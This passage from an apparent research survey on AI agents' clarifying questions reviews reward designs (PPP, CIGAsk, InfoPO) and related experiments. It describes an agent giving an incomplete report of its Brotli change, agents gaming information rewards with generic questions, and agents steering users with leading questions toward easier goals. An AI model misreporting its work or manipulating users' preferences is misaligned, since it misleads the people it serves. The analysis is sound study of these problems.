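In one demonstration, a developer asked an agent to "Add Brotli decoding support" to Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. Brotli is a compression format, and the new feature needs version 1.25 of another library, urllib3, but Requests still accepts versions back to 1.21.1. The agent reported that Brotli was supported when available, but didn't mention that users with an older urllib3 would read about Brotli in the documentation and not get it. The developer might have wanted to raise the minimum version, show a warning or leave things as they were, and the agent couldn't tell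 which from the request.

Agents rarely describe their assumptions this clearly by default. In 40 small coding tasks, Claude Code reported 70 decisions in its final messages, but only 2.9% of them included what was unspecified, what the agent chose and a plausible alternative. With the plugin, it reported 67 decisions, and 46.3% included all three. Of the 262 decisions in the combined list, 116 were missing from the agent's own report and came only from the plugin's separate review of the code.

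Stating an assumption instead of asking a question works well when the user can easily reverse the choice. If the agent exports every order and tells the owner so, changing the export may take a few minutes. This works badly when the action is hard to undo, and it always relies on the user reading the report. The plugin experiment measured how complete the reports were, but not whether developers read them or caught more mistakes.

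### Answers lose value while the agent works

Looking first delays the question, and a delayed answer can be less useful. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by controlling when the agent received a missing fact. They took 84 incomplete tasks from LHAW, disabled the tool for asking questions, and inserted a user message with the missing fact after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions it normally needed. A typical message began "By the way, I should have mentioned". They tested four models with repeated attempts, for a total of more than 6,000 runs.

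Their explanation is that actions taken without the missing fact commit the agent to a particular path. They express this as an upper limit on the value of the answer at time t:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) · (1 − C(t))

VOI(0) is the value of having the answer at the start, and C(t) is the share of actions so far that depended on the missing fact. If 40% of them did, at most 60% of the original value remains, and the effort of undoing bad work can reduce it further.

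The table shows results for missing goals (what to produce) and missing inputs (which data to use). MCP-Atlas tasks are short, taking 6 to 20 actions with various software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tasks are software repairs that can take more than 100 actions. Each figure is the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

| When the agent got the fact | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, input |
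|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% of the actions | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal after 10% of the actions, or two actions into a 20-action task, was almost as good as knowing it from the start. After 30%, or six actions, the benefit had fallen from 40 points to 10.

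Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway through a task. The MCP-Atlas figures don't support that very well, since an input fact that arrived after 30% of the actions improved the result by only 3 points over never receiving it. They also conclude that an answer in the second half of a task is worse than no answer. But on SWE-Bench Pro, even an answer after 90% of the actions added 25 points for goals and 12 for inputs. Each column rests on only 18 to 28 combinations of model and task, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance. The steep early drop for goals on short tasks is the most convincing result.

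This drop is evidence against building on a guess, but much weaker evidence against looking first. An agent that reads the ticket before writing any code hasn't committed to anything. The experiment can't separate the effects of looking and building, because the agents were working normally when the message arrived and had no reason to hold back. It makes sense for the shop agent to spend a minute reading, then ask about the filter if necessary, and only then start on the export.

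Agents don't usually work in that order. Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which three models could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier on this basis, but every task had something missing, so asking in half of them doesn't by itself show over-asking.

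### When to stop searching

An agent can also take the look-first rule too far. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies this with DiscoBench, a set of 211 web research questions, mostly in Chinese, containing 463 planted ambiguities. Each question is a chain of steps, and a wrong answer at one step can misdirect the rest of the search.

One chain begins with a game by Pathea Games that "won an award" and then moves to the earlier game in the series. Two of the studio's games fit the description, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. The agent can confirm by searching that both won awards, but searching can't show which one the user meant. If the agent asks, the simulated user remembers that the game won a bronze prize at the GWB Indie Game Awards, and the agent can identify *Sandrock*.

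Tao and colleagues sorted the agents' behaviour at 146 ambiguous steps that nine models had all reached. The average success rates were:

| What the agent did | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Guessed after no more than three searches | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |

Long searches that ended in a guess did worse than quick guesses for eight of the nine models, though the gap was sometimes tiny, as with MiMo-v2.5-Pro (53.6% against 53.3%).

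The agents chose how long to search, and they probably searched longer at harder steps, so these results don't show that extra searching makes an agent's guess worse. A controlled test would make the same agent stop after different numbers of searches at the same step. Asking also had a high success rate partly because the simulated user was designed to always have a clue that resolves the ambiguity. Even so, an agent that has found two equally good candidates gains little from more evidence that both exist.

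The search model of Wang, Liu and Wang can help an agent decide when to stop searching. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The next search then has a 21% chance of success after one failure and 14% after two. In the shop, a one-minute search is worth trying before a five-minute question only if its chance of success is above 20%, so the agent should search twice and then ask. These numbers are illustrative, but with similar ones, an agent should ask well before its fifth search.

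The agents tested in DiscoBench almost never asked before searching. The highest rate was Gemini 3.1 Pro's, at 4.8% of the ambiguous steps. At 52.7% of the ambiguous steps, Hunyuan 3.0 Preview searched more than three times and then guessed. So in web research, these agents already look first, and their main problem is not asking afterwards.

A general reminder helps only partly. When Tao and colleagues told agents to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary, the average F1 score for detecting ambiguity across ten models rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, but the share of questions answered correctly rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 got better at detecting ambiguity but slightly worse at answering, which suggests that good questions don't help much if the agent makes mistakes afterwards.

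### What a log would have to show

To judge a question from an agent's log, an evaluator needs to know what the agent asked, what it had read before asking, and whether it could have found the answer with reasonable effort.

Good logs already show which files the agent opened and what was in them. Gulati and colleagues, for example, record each action with its result, along with the full conversation. A judge model could search these records for the answer to the agent's question. CONTRA's citation rule would help, because the judge would have to quote the line that answers the question and couldn't simply declare the answer obvious.

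The effort needed to find the answer is harder to measure, because it depends on files the agent never opened. In an artificial test, the designer can plant the answer in a known place. For real work, an evaluator could restore the state from just before the agent asked, remove the tool for asking, and run the agent ten times to see how often it finds the answer and how long it takes. The agent should have to quote its source each time, so that a lucky guess isn't counted as a successful search. LHAW's check for benign gaps is a simpler version of this method, applied to whole tasks.

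Repeated runs also guard against hindsight bias. Once an evaluator knows that the filter rule is on line 40 of an old configuration file, it seems easy to find. If only one run in ten opens that file, the agent had little reason to look there and was right to ask, but if eight find the rule within a minute, the question wasted the owner's time. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, so cases near the 20% threshold should stay unlabelled or get more runs.

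A written answer can also be out of date, like the ingredient prices in the candy-blending task of Tang and colleagues. If an agent finds a price and asks whether it is still current, it couldn't have learned that from the file. The evaluator should therefore mark a question as self-answerable only if the source was reliable enough to act on.

The evaluator should also test moments when the agent didn't ask, because otherwise training on the test would encourage silent guesses. This means finding the points where the agent made a choice that the request left open, such as exporting every order, and running the same search from there. If no run reveals what the owner wanted, and the wrong choice would mean an hour of rework, the agent should have asked.

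## PPP training: charging the agent for the effort its questions cause

PPP, a training method from Carnegie Mellon University and the coding-agent company OpenHands, penalizes an agent for its questions according to how much work each one gives the user. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that PPP made an agent ask far more often about vague requests while keeping its questions easy for a simulated user to answer. The same simulated user rated the effort, though, so a person might find some of the questions harder.

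### How UserVille rates a question

PPP stands for productive, proactive and personalized. Training takes place in an environment called UserVille, where a language model rewrites a precise task description into a vague one that keeps the intent but omits the details. The agent sees only the vague version, while a simulated user, played by GPT-5-Nano, has the precise version as its hidden goal.

Sun and colleagues used two kinds of task. In code localisation, the agent must name the functions that need changing to fix a bug. In the research tasks, it must answer a hard question by searching and reading documents.

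Whenever the simulated user replies to a question, it also rates the effort the question required:

| Effort | How the simulated user replied | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | It answered from the precise request | +0.05 for the whole session, if every question was low-effort |
| Medium | It could not or would not answer | −0.1 for each question |
| High | It used information from outside the precise request, which a person might have to get by reading documentation or exploring the code | −0.5 for each question |

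In one of the paper's examples, an agent repeatedly fails to reproduce a bug in a Python program, then asks the user which data column triggers the error. The simulated user replies with the exact sequence of steps, and the agent fixes the bug. The question counts as low-effort because the precise bug report contained the steps.

The full reward adds three terms:

R = task success + effort term + preference term

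Task success is a score from 0 to 1. The preference term depends on how well the agent follows a simulated user's stated preferences, such as very short questions, multiple-choice questions only, or no questions at all. Of the 20 preferences, 12 are for training and 8 are for testing.

If a failed task wastes an hour of the user's time, as in the export-button example, the penalty for a medium-effort question is equivalent to 6 minutes and the penalty for a high-effort one to 30 minutes. Leaving aside the small bonus, the agent gains from a high-effort question only if the answer raises its chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. This is the value-of-information rule with the user's effort built into the reward.

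However, the agent loses nothing for a low-effort question, and its bonus is the same whether it asks one or ten, even though the shop owner would spend 5 minutes on each. Some simulated users want fewer questions, but one expects at least three rounds. With that user, the agent loses a full point for each missing round, so if it asks only once, it loses 2 points, twice what it can earn by completing the task.

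### High effort is nearly the same as self-answerable

If a user would have to explore the codebase to answer a question, the agent could usually explore it instead, since it has the same files and the tools to search them. High-effort questions are therefore nearly the same as questions the agent could answer itself, and the 0.5 penalty mainly penalizes the agent for handing its own work to the user. Sun and colleagues cite research suggesting that people prefer to supply the main idea and leave the details of the environment to the agent.

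But some high-effort questions are necessary. Suppose the shop's accountant needs certain tax columns in the export, and nobody has written down which ones. The agent has to ask the owner, who would have to phone the accountant to find out. UserVille would give the question a penalty of 0.5. That may fairly reflect the owner's effort, but it shouldn't count as evidence of over-asking.

The more serious mismatch is that UserVille can reward the agent for asking a question it could have answered itself. In the shop, the owner knows the filter rule, but it is also in the ticket. In UserVille, the rule would be in the precise request, so the simulated user would answer at once and rate the question low-effort. The agent would then get its bonus, even though the real owner responded to the same question by pointing to the ticket.

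This happens because the rating depends on where the user finds the answer rather than where the agent could have found it. The reward in *Asking What Matters* avoids this problem with a separate check of the context. PPP has a version of the look-first rule only as one simulated user's preference. That user deducts 0.1 for each question the agent asks without first trying to solve the problem.

### What changes without the effort term

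Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, with the full reward and with parts of it removed. They then tested it on vague versions of 488 code tasks and 100 research tasks.

The proactivity score is the share of sessions in which the user's effort stayed low. A session also fails if the agent gets a vague task wrong without asking anything, because the user then has to find and correct the mistake. The score therefore penalizes some under-asking as well as over-asking.

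| Model | Code: task score | Code: proactivity | Research: task score | Research: proactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 18.2 | 37.6 |
| Full PPP reward | 56.3 | 75.6 | 26.6 | 47.7 |
| PPP without the effort term | 53.4 | 37.8 | 23.0 | 44.8 |
| Task success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 25.5 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 55.8 | 36.6 | 22.5 | 43.2 |

On code tasks, the effort term doubled the proactivity score, from 37.8 to 75.6. Without it, the score fell during training, even though the agent became much better at the task itself.

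During training with the full reward, the average number of questions per session rose from about 0.5 to 1.2. Low-effort questions increased steadily, medium-effort questions rose and then fell, and high-effort questions stayed rare. When the reward left out the effort term, the agent asked more and more medium- and high-effort questions. Sun and colleagues call this model "lazy" because it relied on the user for information instead of finding it itself.

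Penalizing the agent for the effort its questions cause didn't noticeably lower its task score on code, which was 56.3 with the full reward and 56.8 with the task-only reward. Removing the preference term raised proactivity further, to 87.2, possibly because some preferences lead the agent to ask unnecessary questions.

On research tasks, the effort term raised proactivity by only about 3 points. One possible reason is that the training formula limits each attempt's total reward to between 0 and 1. Research answers score 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the agent asks one high-effort question and gets the answer wrong, its total is −0.5, which the formula raises to 0, so the penalty has no effect. Even after training, the agent got about 73% of the research tasks wrong, so this would happen often. Code localisation gives partial credit, so there is usually some reward for the penalty to reduce.

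The limit also rewards high-effort questions when the agent is likely to fail. Suppose such a question raises its chance of a correct answer from 0 to 10%. Without the limit, asking would lower the expected reward by 0.4 (0.1 − 0.5). With the limit, the agent gets 0.5 in the 10% of cases where it succeeds and 0 otherwise, so asking raises the expected reward by 0.05. A designer could prevent this by letting totals go below zero.

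### Asking more on vague requests

After training, the agent asked at least one question on 100% of the vague code tasks, up from 50%, and on 85% of the vague research tasks, up from 51%. The rate stayed low on precise requests in both domains, so the agent hadn't simply learned to ask on every task.

The training data probably helped, because Sun and colleagues included 12 vague versions of each task, each with a different user preference, and one precise version. HiL-Bench has no complete tasks, so it can't be used to train or test agents on telling vague requests from precise ones. An ask rate of 100% is still suspiciously high, since the agent could probably have worked out what some of the vague code requests meant by reading the code.

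The agent was trained only on code localisation, but its habit of asking questions carried over to full software repair, a harder task. On 100 repairs with vague requests, the average number of questions rose from 0.1 to 1.8 after training, and the success rate rose from 29% to around 36%. With precise requests, the success rate fell slightly, from 55.8% to around 53%, though a change of about three tasks in 100 could easily be due to chance.

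### Effort ratings from a simulated user

The same trained agent gets quite different effort ratings from different simulated users. On code tasks, its proactivity score was 74.9 with GPT-4o as the user, 75.6 with GPT-5-Nano and 89.5 with GPT-5. That gap of nearly 15 points is almost half the gain from training, and only the model that answered and rated the questions changed. Sun and colleagues describe the variation across simulated users as small and see it as a sign of robustness. That is reasonable for the task score, which stayed between 54.7 and 58.1, but harder to support for proactivity.

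Ratings from people would be a better test. Sun and colleagues list their reliance on simulated users as a limitation and write that studies with real users would strengthen the findings.

People would probably rate some questions as harder than the simulated user does, because of how UserVille defines effort. One example is a generic question such as "Can you give more details about the expected behaviour?" The simulated user can answer by copying the relevant paragraph from the precise description in its prompt, so the question counts as low-effort. A programmer would have to work out which details the agent is missing and then write them down. HiL-Bench's judge would reject the question as too broad, but UserVille would count it towards the bonus.

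Even a specific question can be harder for a real person to answer than for the simulated user. In the Python bug example, the simulated user could supply the exact steps because the precise report contained them. Someone who ran into the bug last week might have to open the program and reproduce the error before answering. UserVille's low-effort class assumes that the user already knows everything in the precise request, but real users often send vague requests because they haven't worked out the details.

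PPP therefore shows that penalizing effort changes how an agent asks, but the agent learns to reduce the effort that the simulated user reports. To set more accurate penalties, a designer could have people answer a sample of the agent's questions and record how long each answer took and whether they had to look anything up. If the supposedly low-effort questions took 3 minutes on average and a failed task wasted an hour, each question should carry a penalty of 0.05, because 3 minutes is a twentieth of an hour, whereas PPP currently gives a 0.05 bonus for asking them.

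A simulated user with a fixed hidden goal can't be persuaded to want something else, so its effort ratings don't penalize leading questions.

### What poor questions cost people who search the web

Before PPP, researchers had measured how people react to clarifying questions, mostly in web and product search. Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) found in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* that high-quality questions improved people's search performance and satisfaction, while low- and mid-quality ones did harm. They concluded that a search engine may do better to ask nothing if it has only mediocre questions.

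A smaller experiment from the same year gave more detailed but less clear-cut results. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people search for information on set topics and bookmark relevant pages. When the topic was the city of Bellevue, Washington, a high-quality question asked which Bellevue the person meant and listed five options. A mid-quality question asked whether they wanted Bellevue in Nebraska, and a low-quality one asked what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

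On the search page, some participants saw no questions, some saw one after every search, and others saw one only some of the time. The last two rows of the table come from sessions with a question after every search, in which the quality could vary from one question to the next.

| Questions in the session | Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | Positive ratings for helpfulness | Session length | Relevant pages per minute |
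|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% | 67 seconds | 1.7 |
| Low-quality only | 3.00 | 22% | 69 seconds | 1.9 |
| Mid-quality only | 3.63 | 50% | 56 seconds | 1.7 |
| High-quality only | 3.65 | 72% | 90 seconds | 2.0 |
| After every search, some low-quality | 3.17 | 52% | 102 seconds | 1.3 |
| After every search, some high-quality | 3.32 | 62% | 109 seconds | 1.4 |

People who saw only low-quality questions were the least satisfied, and 70% of them rated helpfulness negatively. Yet they found relevant pages slightly faster than people who saw no questions, so poor questions seem to have annoyed people more than they hindered them in this experiment. People who saw mid-quality questions were more satisfied than those who saw none, which conflicts with the finding that mid-quality questions do harm.

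Constant questions more clearly slowed people down. Sessions with a question after every search lasted more than 50% longer than sessions without questions, and people found fewer relevant pages per minute. They were also no more satisfied, even when some of the questions were good.

The experiment used only four search tasks, and Zou and colleagues report no statistically significant differences in satisfaction. The results are consistent with the idea that an agent should ask selectively, but they are too weak to determine how much to penalize a bad question.

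A poor question may also make people pay less attention to the next one, or to the work that comes with it. When a high-quality question followed a low-quality one, people spent an average of 18 seconds on the results page and bookmarked 0.32 relevant pages, compared with 31 seconds and 0.65 pages when it followed another high-quality question. If the effect is real, PPP can't account for it, because it adds up the penalties question by question.

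Searchers could also ignore a question they didn't like. They clicked an answer to only 26% of the low-quality questions, compared with 66% of the mid-quality and 63% of the high-quality ones. Users can't so easily ignore an agent that has stopped work to wait for their reply, so the search experiments may understate how much a poor question from an agent burdens them.

People will tolerate many questions if the questions seem useful. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) tested a system that asked questions to help people find a product. Participants were willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average, far more than the one or two that the PPP agent asked. Most continued until they reached the product, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. Between 66% and 84% found the system helpful.

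The same experiment found that 12% to 17% of the answers contradicted the description of the product the person was looking for. A simulated user that reads its answers from a precise request should make such mistakes much less often, so training with one can make asking look more reliable than it is. In the shop, asking about the filter takes 5 minutes if the owner always answers correctly. If 15% of answers are wrong and each leads to an hour of rework, the average time rises to 14 minutes. Guessing takes 18 minutes, so asking then saves only 4 minutes instead of 13.

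## CIGAsk and InfoPO: rewarding a question for what its answer changes

PPP penalizes an agent for the effort its questions cause. A designer can instead reward each question for the information its answer brings, so uninformative questions get no reward. The usual measure is information gain, which is how much an answer raises the probability a model assigns to the truth.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used this measure to train a small model that writes questions for customer-service agents. The reward was the log-probability of the user's full goal after the question and answer, minus its log-probability before them. The agent completed 17.8% of its tasks with the trained question writer and 15.4% when it couldn't ask, a difference of only about four of the 165 test tasks. The drop in questions is more convincing,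 from an average of 4.2 per task with the untrained question writer to 1.3 with the trained one. Subtracting the earlier log-probability seems to matter a lot. When the reward counted only how likely the goal was after the answer, success fell to 12.8%, probably because the model earned credit for what the conversation had already revealed.

Being surer of the goal doesn't always lead to a better result, though. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information, where asking carries no penalty and the agent's only aim is certainty. In the candy-blending task, an agent with that aim would ask the price of glucose syrup, even though the answer can't change the best blend. CIGAsk and InfoPO come closer to the value-of-information rule because they measure how a reply changes the final answer or the agent's next action.

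### How CIGAsk scores a question

CIGAsk is a training method from the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, used it to train models to answer questions about tables and passages, mainly from financial reports. The first three letters stand for counterfactual information gain, which compares the real conversation with the same conversation minus the user's reply. A frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, scores both versions:

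IG = log P(correct answer, given the conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer, given the conversation without it)

The result is positive if the reply made the correct answer more likely. CIGAsk limits the result to the range −0.5 to 2, then multiplies it by 0.3. A reply reaches the upper limit when it makes the correct answer about 7.4 times as likely.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" The table has figures for 2018 and 2019, and the user means the 2019 figure, 73,260. Suppose the frozen copy gives that figure a probability of 40% before the agent asks which period the user means, and 90% after the user says 2019. The information gain is log(0.9/0.4), or 0.81, which adds 0.24 to the reward. A model without this training instead asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user only repeated the request, which would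 leave the probability at about 40%, so the question would add nothing to the reward. The model then gave a wrong total of 131,028.

A model that never asks never receives this reward, so it can't learn from it. CIGAsk therefore adds a term that depends on whether the training data labels the request as ambiguous:

| Request | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
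| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Li and colleagues give no bonus for not asking on a clear request because they wanted to reserve the positive bonus for asking when a request is ambiguous. This makes the agent more likely to ask. If the agent estimates a probability p that the request is ambiguous, the average reward is 0.6p − 0.3 for asking and −0.3p for not asking, so asking is better when p is above one third. If not asking on a clear request also earned 0.3, asking would be better only when p was above one half.

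Any question asked in response to an ambiguous request gets the same 0.3 bonus, so "Could you provide more context?" gets as much as the question about the period. Their rewards can differ only in the information gain and the score for the final answer.

### What each part of the reward changed

Li and colleagues removed parts of the reward in turn and tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,952 financial questions. The F1 score measures how closely the model's answer matches the correct one.

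| Reward | F1, all requests | F1 when the model asked | Asked on ambiguous requests | Asked on clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 79.5% | 76.8% | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without information gain | 74.4% | 70.0% | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without the ambiguity term | 73.6% | 73.3% | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Without either | 68.3% | 65.7% | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The ambiguity term mostly determined whether the model asked, while information gain made its questions more useful. But adding information gain also made the model ask on more of the clear requests, 26.0% instead of 16.7%. Only about 16% of requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so when the fully trained model asked, the request was clear roughly three times in five. When Li and colleagues trained a different model, Gemma-2-9B, with the same method, it asked on 81.3% of ambiguous requests but only 3.1% of clear ones. Each result comes from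 a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The frozen copy also matters. When the model being trained scored its own questions instead, F1 fell to 60.7% and the model asked for clarification on only 23.3% of ambiguous requests.

The simulated user helps discourage vague questions. Li and colleagues told it to answer only what the agent asked and to push back on requests for "more details". Deng and colleagues also used a strict simulated user, because one that reveals the goal in reply to any question lets the model earn the reward without learning to ask well.

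Unreliable replies also weaken the training. When a small model with 3 billion parameters played the user, F1 fell to 67.7%. Li and colleagues checked eight of its replies, and only one matched what the user was supposed to mean. If the simulated user gives the wrong year, a good question about the year can lose reward.

An information reward discourages some questions that the agent could answer itself. If the agent has already read the shop owner's ticket, the owner's reply adds little and the question earns almost no reward. But if the agent hasn't opened the ticket, the question can earn the full reward because the reply is new to the agent, even though a one-minute look-up would have answered it. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) deals more directly with the choice between asking the user and looking something up. It trains one model to write both questions for the user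 and queries for outside sources, and rewards both for the information they bring.

### InfoPO: scoring the next action

CIGAsk needs a correct answer and an ambiguity label for every training request. InfoPO, which Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, introduced, doesn't need either for its information reward. It measures how much the user's reply changed what the agent did next. After each attempt, the same model calculates the probability of its next action twice, once with the real reply and once with the reply replaced by "No information found." The reward is

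r = average over the next action's tokens of [log P(token, with the reply) − log P(token, with the placeholder)]

A token is a word or part of a word. Suppose the shop agent asks about the filter, the owner replies that they want only the filtered orders, and the agent starts to build a filtered export. If the average token in that action is twice as likely with the reply as without it, the reward for the question is log 2, or 0.69. If the agent would have done the same without the reply, the reward is about zero.

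This gives an agent credit for a good question even if it later fails the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning often can't do that, because it learns by comparing the scores of several attempts at the same task. At the start of training on τ²-Bench, a set of long customer-service tasks, all the attempts in 76% of these groups received the same score, so the model could learn nothing from comparing them.

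InfoPO also has a gate that gives the information reward more weight when the attempts have similar task scores. Kong and colleagues report an average score of 0.455 across three sets of tasks, compared with 0.410 for the best of the other reinforcement-learning methods. With the information reward alone, the average was 0.312, not far above the untrained model's 0.267, so an agent evidently also needs to learn which changes in its behaviour help the user.

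Kong and colleagues prove that the reward equals, on average, the mutual information between the user's reply and the agent's next action, a standard measure of how strongly one depends on the other. The proof compares the real reply with an average over all the replies the user might have given, whereas training compares it with a fixed placeholder. Changing the placeholder's wording made little difference to the reward, but the proof still doesn't cover the reward used in training.

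### "Could you tell me more?"

An agent could exploit this reward by asking broad questions. "Could you tell me more?" may bring a long reply that changes the agent's next action a lot without supplying the missing fact. Kong and colleagues checked for this by comparing generic questions with targeted ones, which ask for a specific item such as an order number. They also compared pairs of questions whose replies were similar in length, since length alone might increase the reward.

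| Measure | InfoPO | InfoPO without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top 10% of turns by information reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the top 10% | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average information reward, targeted | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average information reward, generic | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Targeted minus generic, replies of similar length | +0.319 | −0.055 |
| Average turns per task | 10.4 | 13.5 |

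With the gate, targeted questions earned more reward than generic ones, and their advantage was larger after matching for length. Without the gate, generic questions earned slightly more, and conversations became longer. So the information reward alone doesn't prevent the exploit.

Even with the gate, generic questions received more than half as much reward as targeted ones. Some of that reward may be deserved, because the generic group includes openers such as "How can I help you today?", and the reply to an opener can contain the whole request. *Asking What Matters* directly penalizes generic questions and asking several questions about the same missing fact, so these penalties don't depend on how much a reply changes the agent's behaviour.

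The gate is also less sharp than its name suggests. It multiplies the information reward by 1/(1 + e^(s/T)), where s is the spread of the task scores and T is a setting. If every attempt scores the same, the multiplier is 0.5. On two of the three task sets, T is 0.5, so with five attempts that each score 0 or 1, the multiplier never falls below about 0.25. On τ²-Bench, T is 0.05, and mixed results reduce the multiplier to almost zero. A designer copying the method therefore has to choose T with the exploit in mind.

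### When training removes necessary questions

Training can also overcorrect, so that an agent stops asking questions it needs to ask. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) studied this in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, using shopping dialogues where a user asks something like "What size is that jacket?" and the agent must work out which item the user means. The agent gets 1 point for the right item, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question, with a limit of three questions. A question is worth asking if it raises the chance of choosing the right item by more than 5 percentage points.

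An untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, asked on 51.9% of the clear requests but failed to ask on 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. It chose the right item 78.2% of the time and earned an average reward of 0.486. When the researchers told the same model to answer immediately, it was right 79.2% of the time and earned 0.584. Asking lowered its reward without improving its accuracy, and about 87% of its questions didn't rule out any items.

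Few of the model's questions were clarifying questions. In a smaller set of dialogues, 234 of the 368 first replies that counted as questions were offers or follow-ups, such as "Is there anything else you need help with?" The model asked which item the user meant in only 6 of the 368. The researchers hadn't told the model that its job was to identify an item, so these figures probably exaggerate how badly it judges when to clarify.

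Khebour and Krishnaswamy then trained the model to imitate an ideal questioner. It learned to ask about every ambiguous request and no clear ones, and its average reward was 0.938. They then did five runs of reinforcement learning, each starting from this model, with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same dialogue. In one run, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training dialogues. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the dialogues that needed two or more, and its average reward had fallen to 0.881.

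The 0.1 penalty doesn't explain this. With two items left, a guess is right half the time and earns 0 on average, while a question that separates them leads to a reward of 0.9. A more likely cause is that GRPO gave every turn in an attempt the same credit, so it couldn't distinguish a useful question from a wasted one. Only about 9% of the training dialogues needed more than one question, which gave the agent few chances to learn the value of a second question. The share was similar in the test, so the problem had little effect on the average reward.

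The extent of the collapse is uncertain. The paper's results on the smaller set of dialogues suggest that one of the five runs stopped asking questions altogether, which doesn't match the main results.

An information reward could help here because it scores each question separately. In one dialogue with eight possible jackets, three well-chosen questions cut the list to five, then two, then one. If the jackets were equally likely at the start, the rewards would be log(8/5), log(5/2) and log 2, or 0.47, 0.92 and 0.69. The GRPO agent stopped asking with two jackets left and chose the wrong one.

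Khebour and Krishnaswamy used a different solution, BACE. They froze the model that writes the questions and trained only a small chooser that decides whether to ask or answer. All five runs scored about 0.940, and the chooser almost always asked while more than one item was possible. But the agent received a list of the possible items, so its decision was easier than that of the shop agent, which has to detect without such a list that the export could mean two things.

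Some rewards penalize necessary questions directly. AgentAsk, a method from Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) for clarification between AI agents, gives a question 1 point if it settles the matter and −1 if the agent has to ask again. When a problem needs two questions, the first loses a point even if it was a good one.

### Answers that the question produced

An information reward doesn't distinguish an answer that reveals the user's goal from one that the question itself produced. Suppose the shop agent has a 70% chance of building the full export and a 30% chance of building the filtered one, and the owner's reply raises the probability of the matching choice to 95%. If we treat that choice as a single token, InfoPO gives the reply "all orders" a reward of log(0.95/0.70), or 0.31. The reward is the same whether the owner wanted every order from the start or agreed because the agent had said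 that filtering would add complexity.

When 70% of owners want the full export, a neutral question still earns more on average (0.56) than a leading question that sways 80% of the other owners (0.36). But not asking earns zero, so the agent gains from asking the leading question, even though it takes more of the owners' time than a guess would.

CIGAsk could penalize steering because it compares the reply with a known correct answer. If an owner who wants the filtered export gives in and says "all orders", the probability of the filtered export might fall from 30% to 5%, and the information term would be −0.15, its minimum. For that to happen in training, the simulated user would have to be open to persuasion and the designer would have to record its original intent. But CIGAsk's simulated user has a fixed intent, so the leading question would get the same reward as a neutral one, as it would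 in HiL-Bench.

Training on conversations with real people could make the problem worse. If a developer treats whatever the owner finally agreed to as the correct answer, the full export counts as correct once the owner says "Sure, fine." The agent is then rewarded for discovering a preference that its own leading question created.

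## The child who chooses which parent to ask: a formal model of steering by question

A child who can't decide between two careers asks a parent and adopts the answer as their goal. Banking is the easier goal and gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the career. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues use this example in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) to work out when an agent that learns its goal by asking can steer what it learns.

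The shop agent is in the child's position if its reward depends on whatever the owner agrees to. The full export is easier to build, and the agent can word its question so that "all orders" is the likely reply. The paper has theory and a few runs in a tiny simulated world, with no language models or human participants. It can show which ways of learning a goal give an agent a reason to steer, but not how often real agents do it.

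### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

A way of learning a goal is riggable if the agent's actions can shift, on average, which goal it ends up with, and unriggable if they can't. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the world settle the goal and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

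Which label fits the child depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| The child's belief | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
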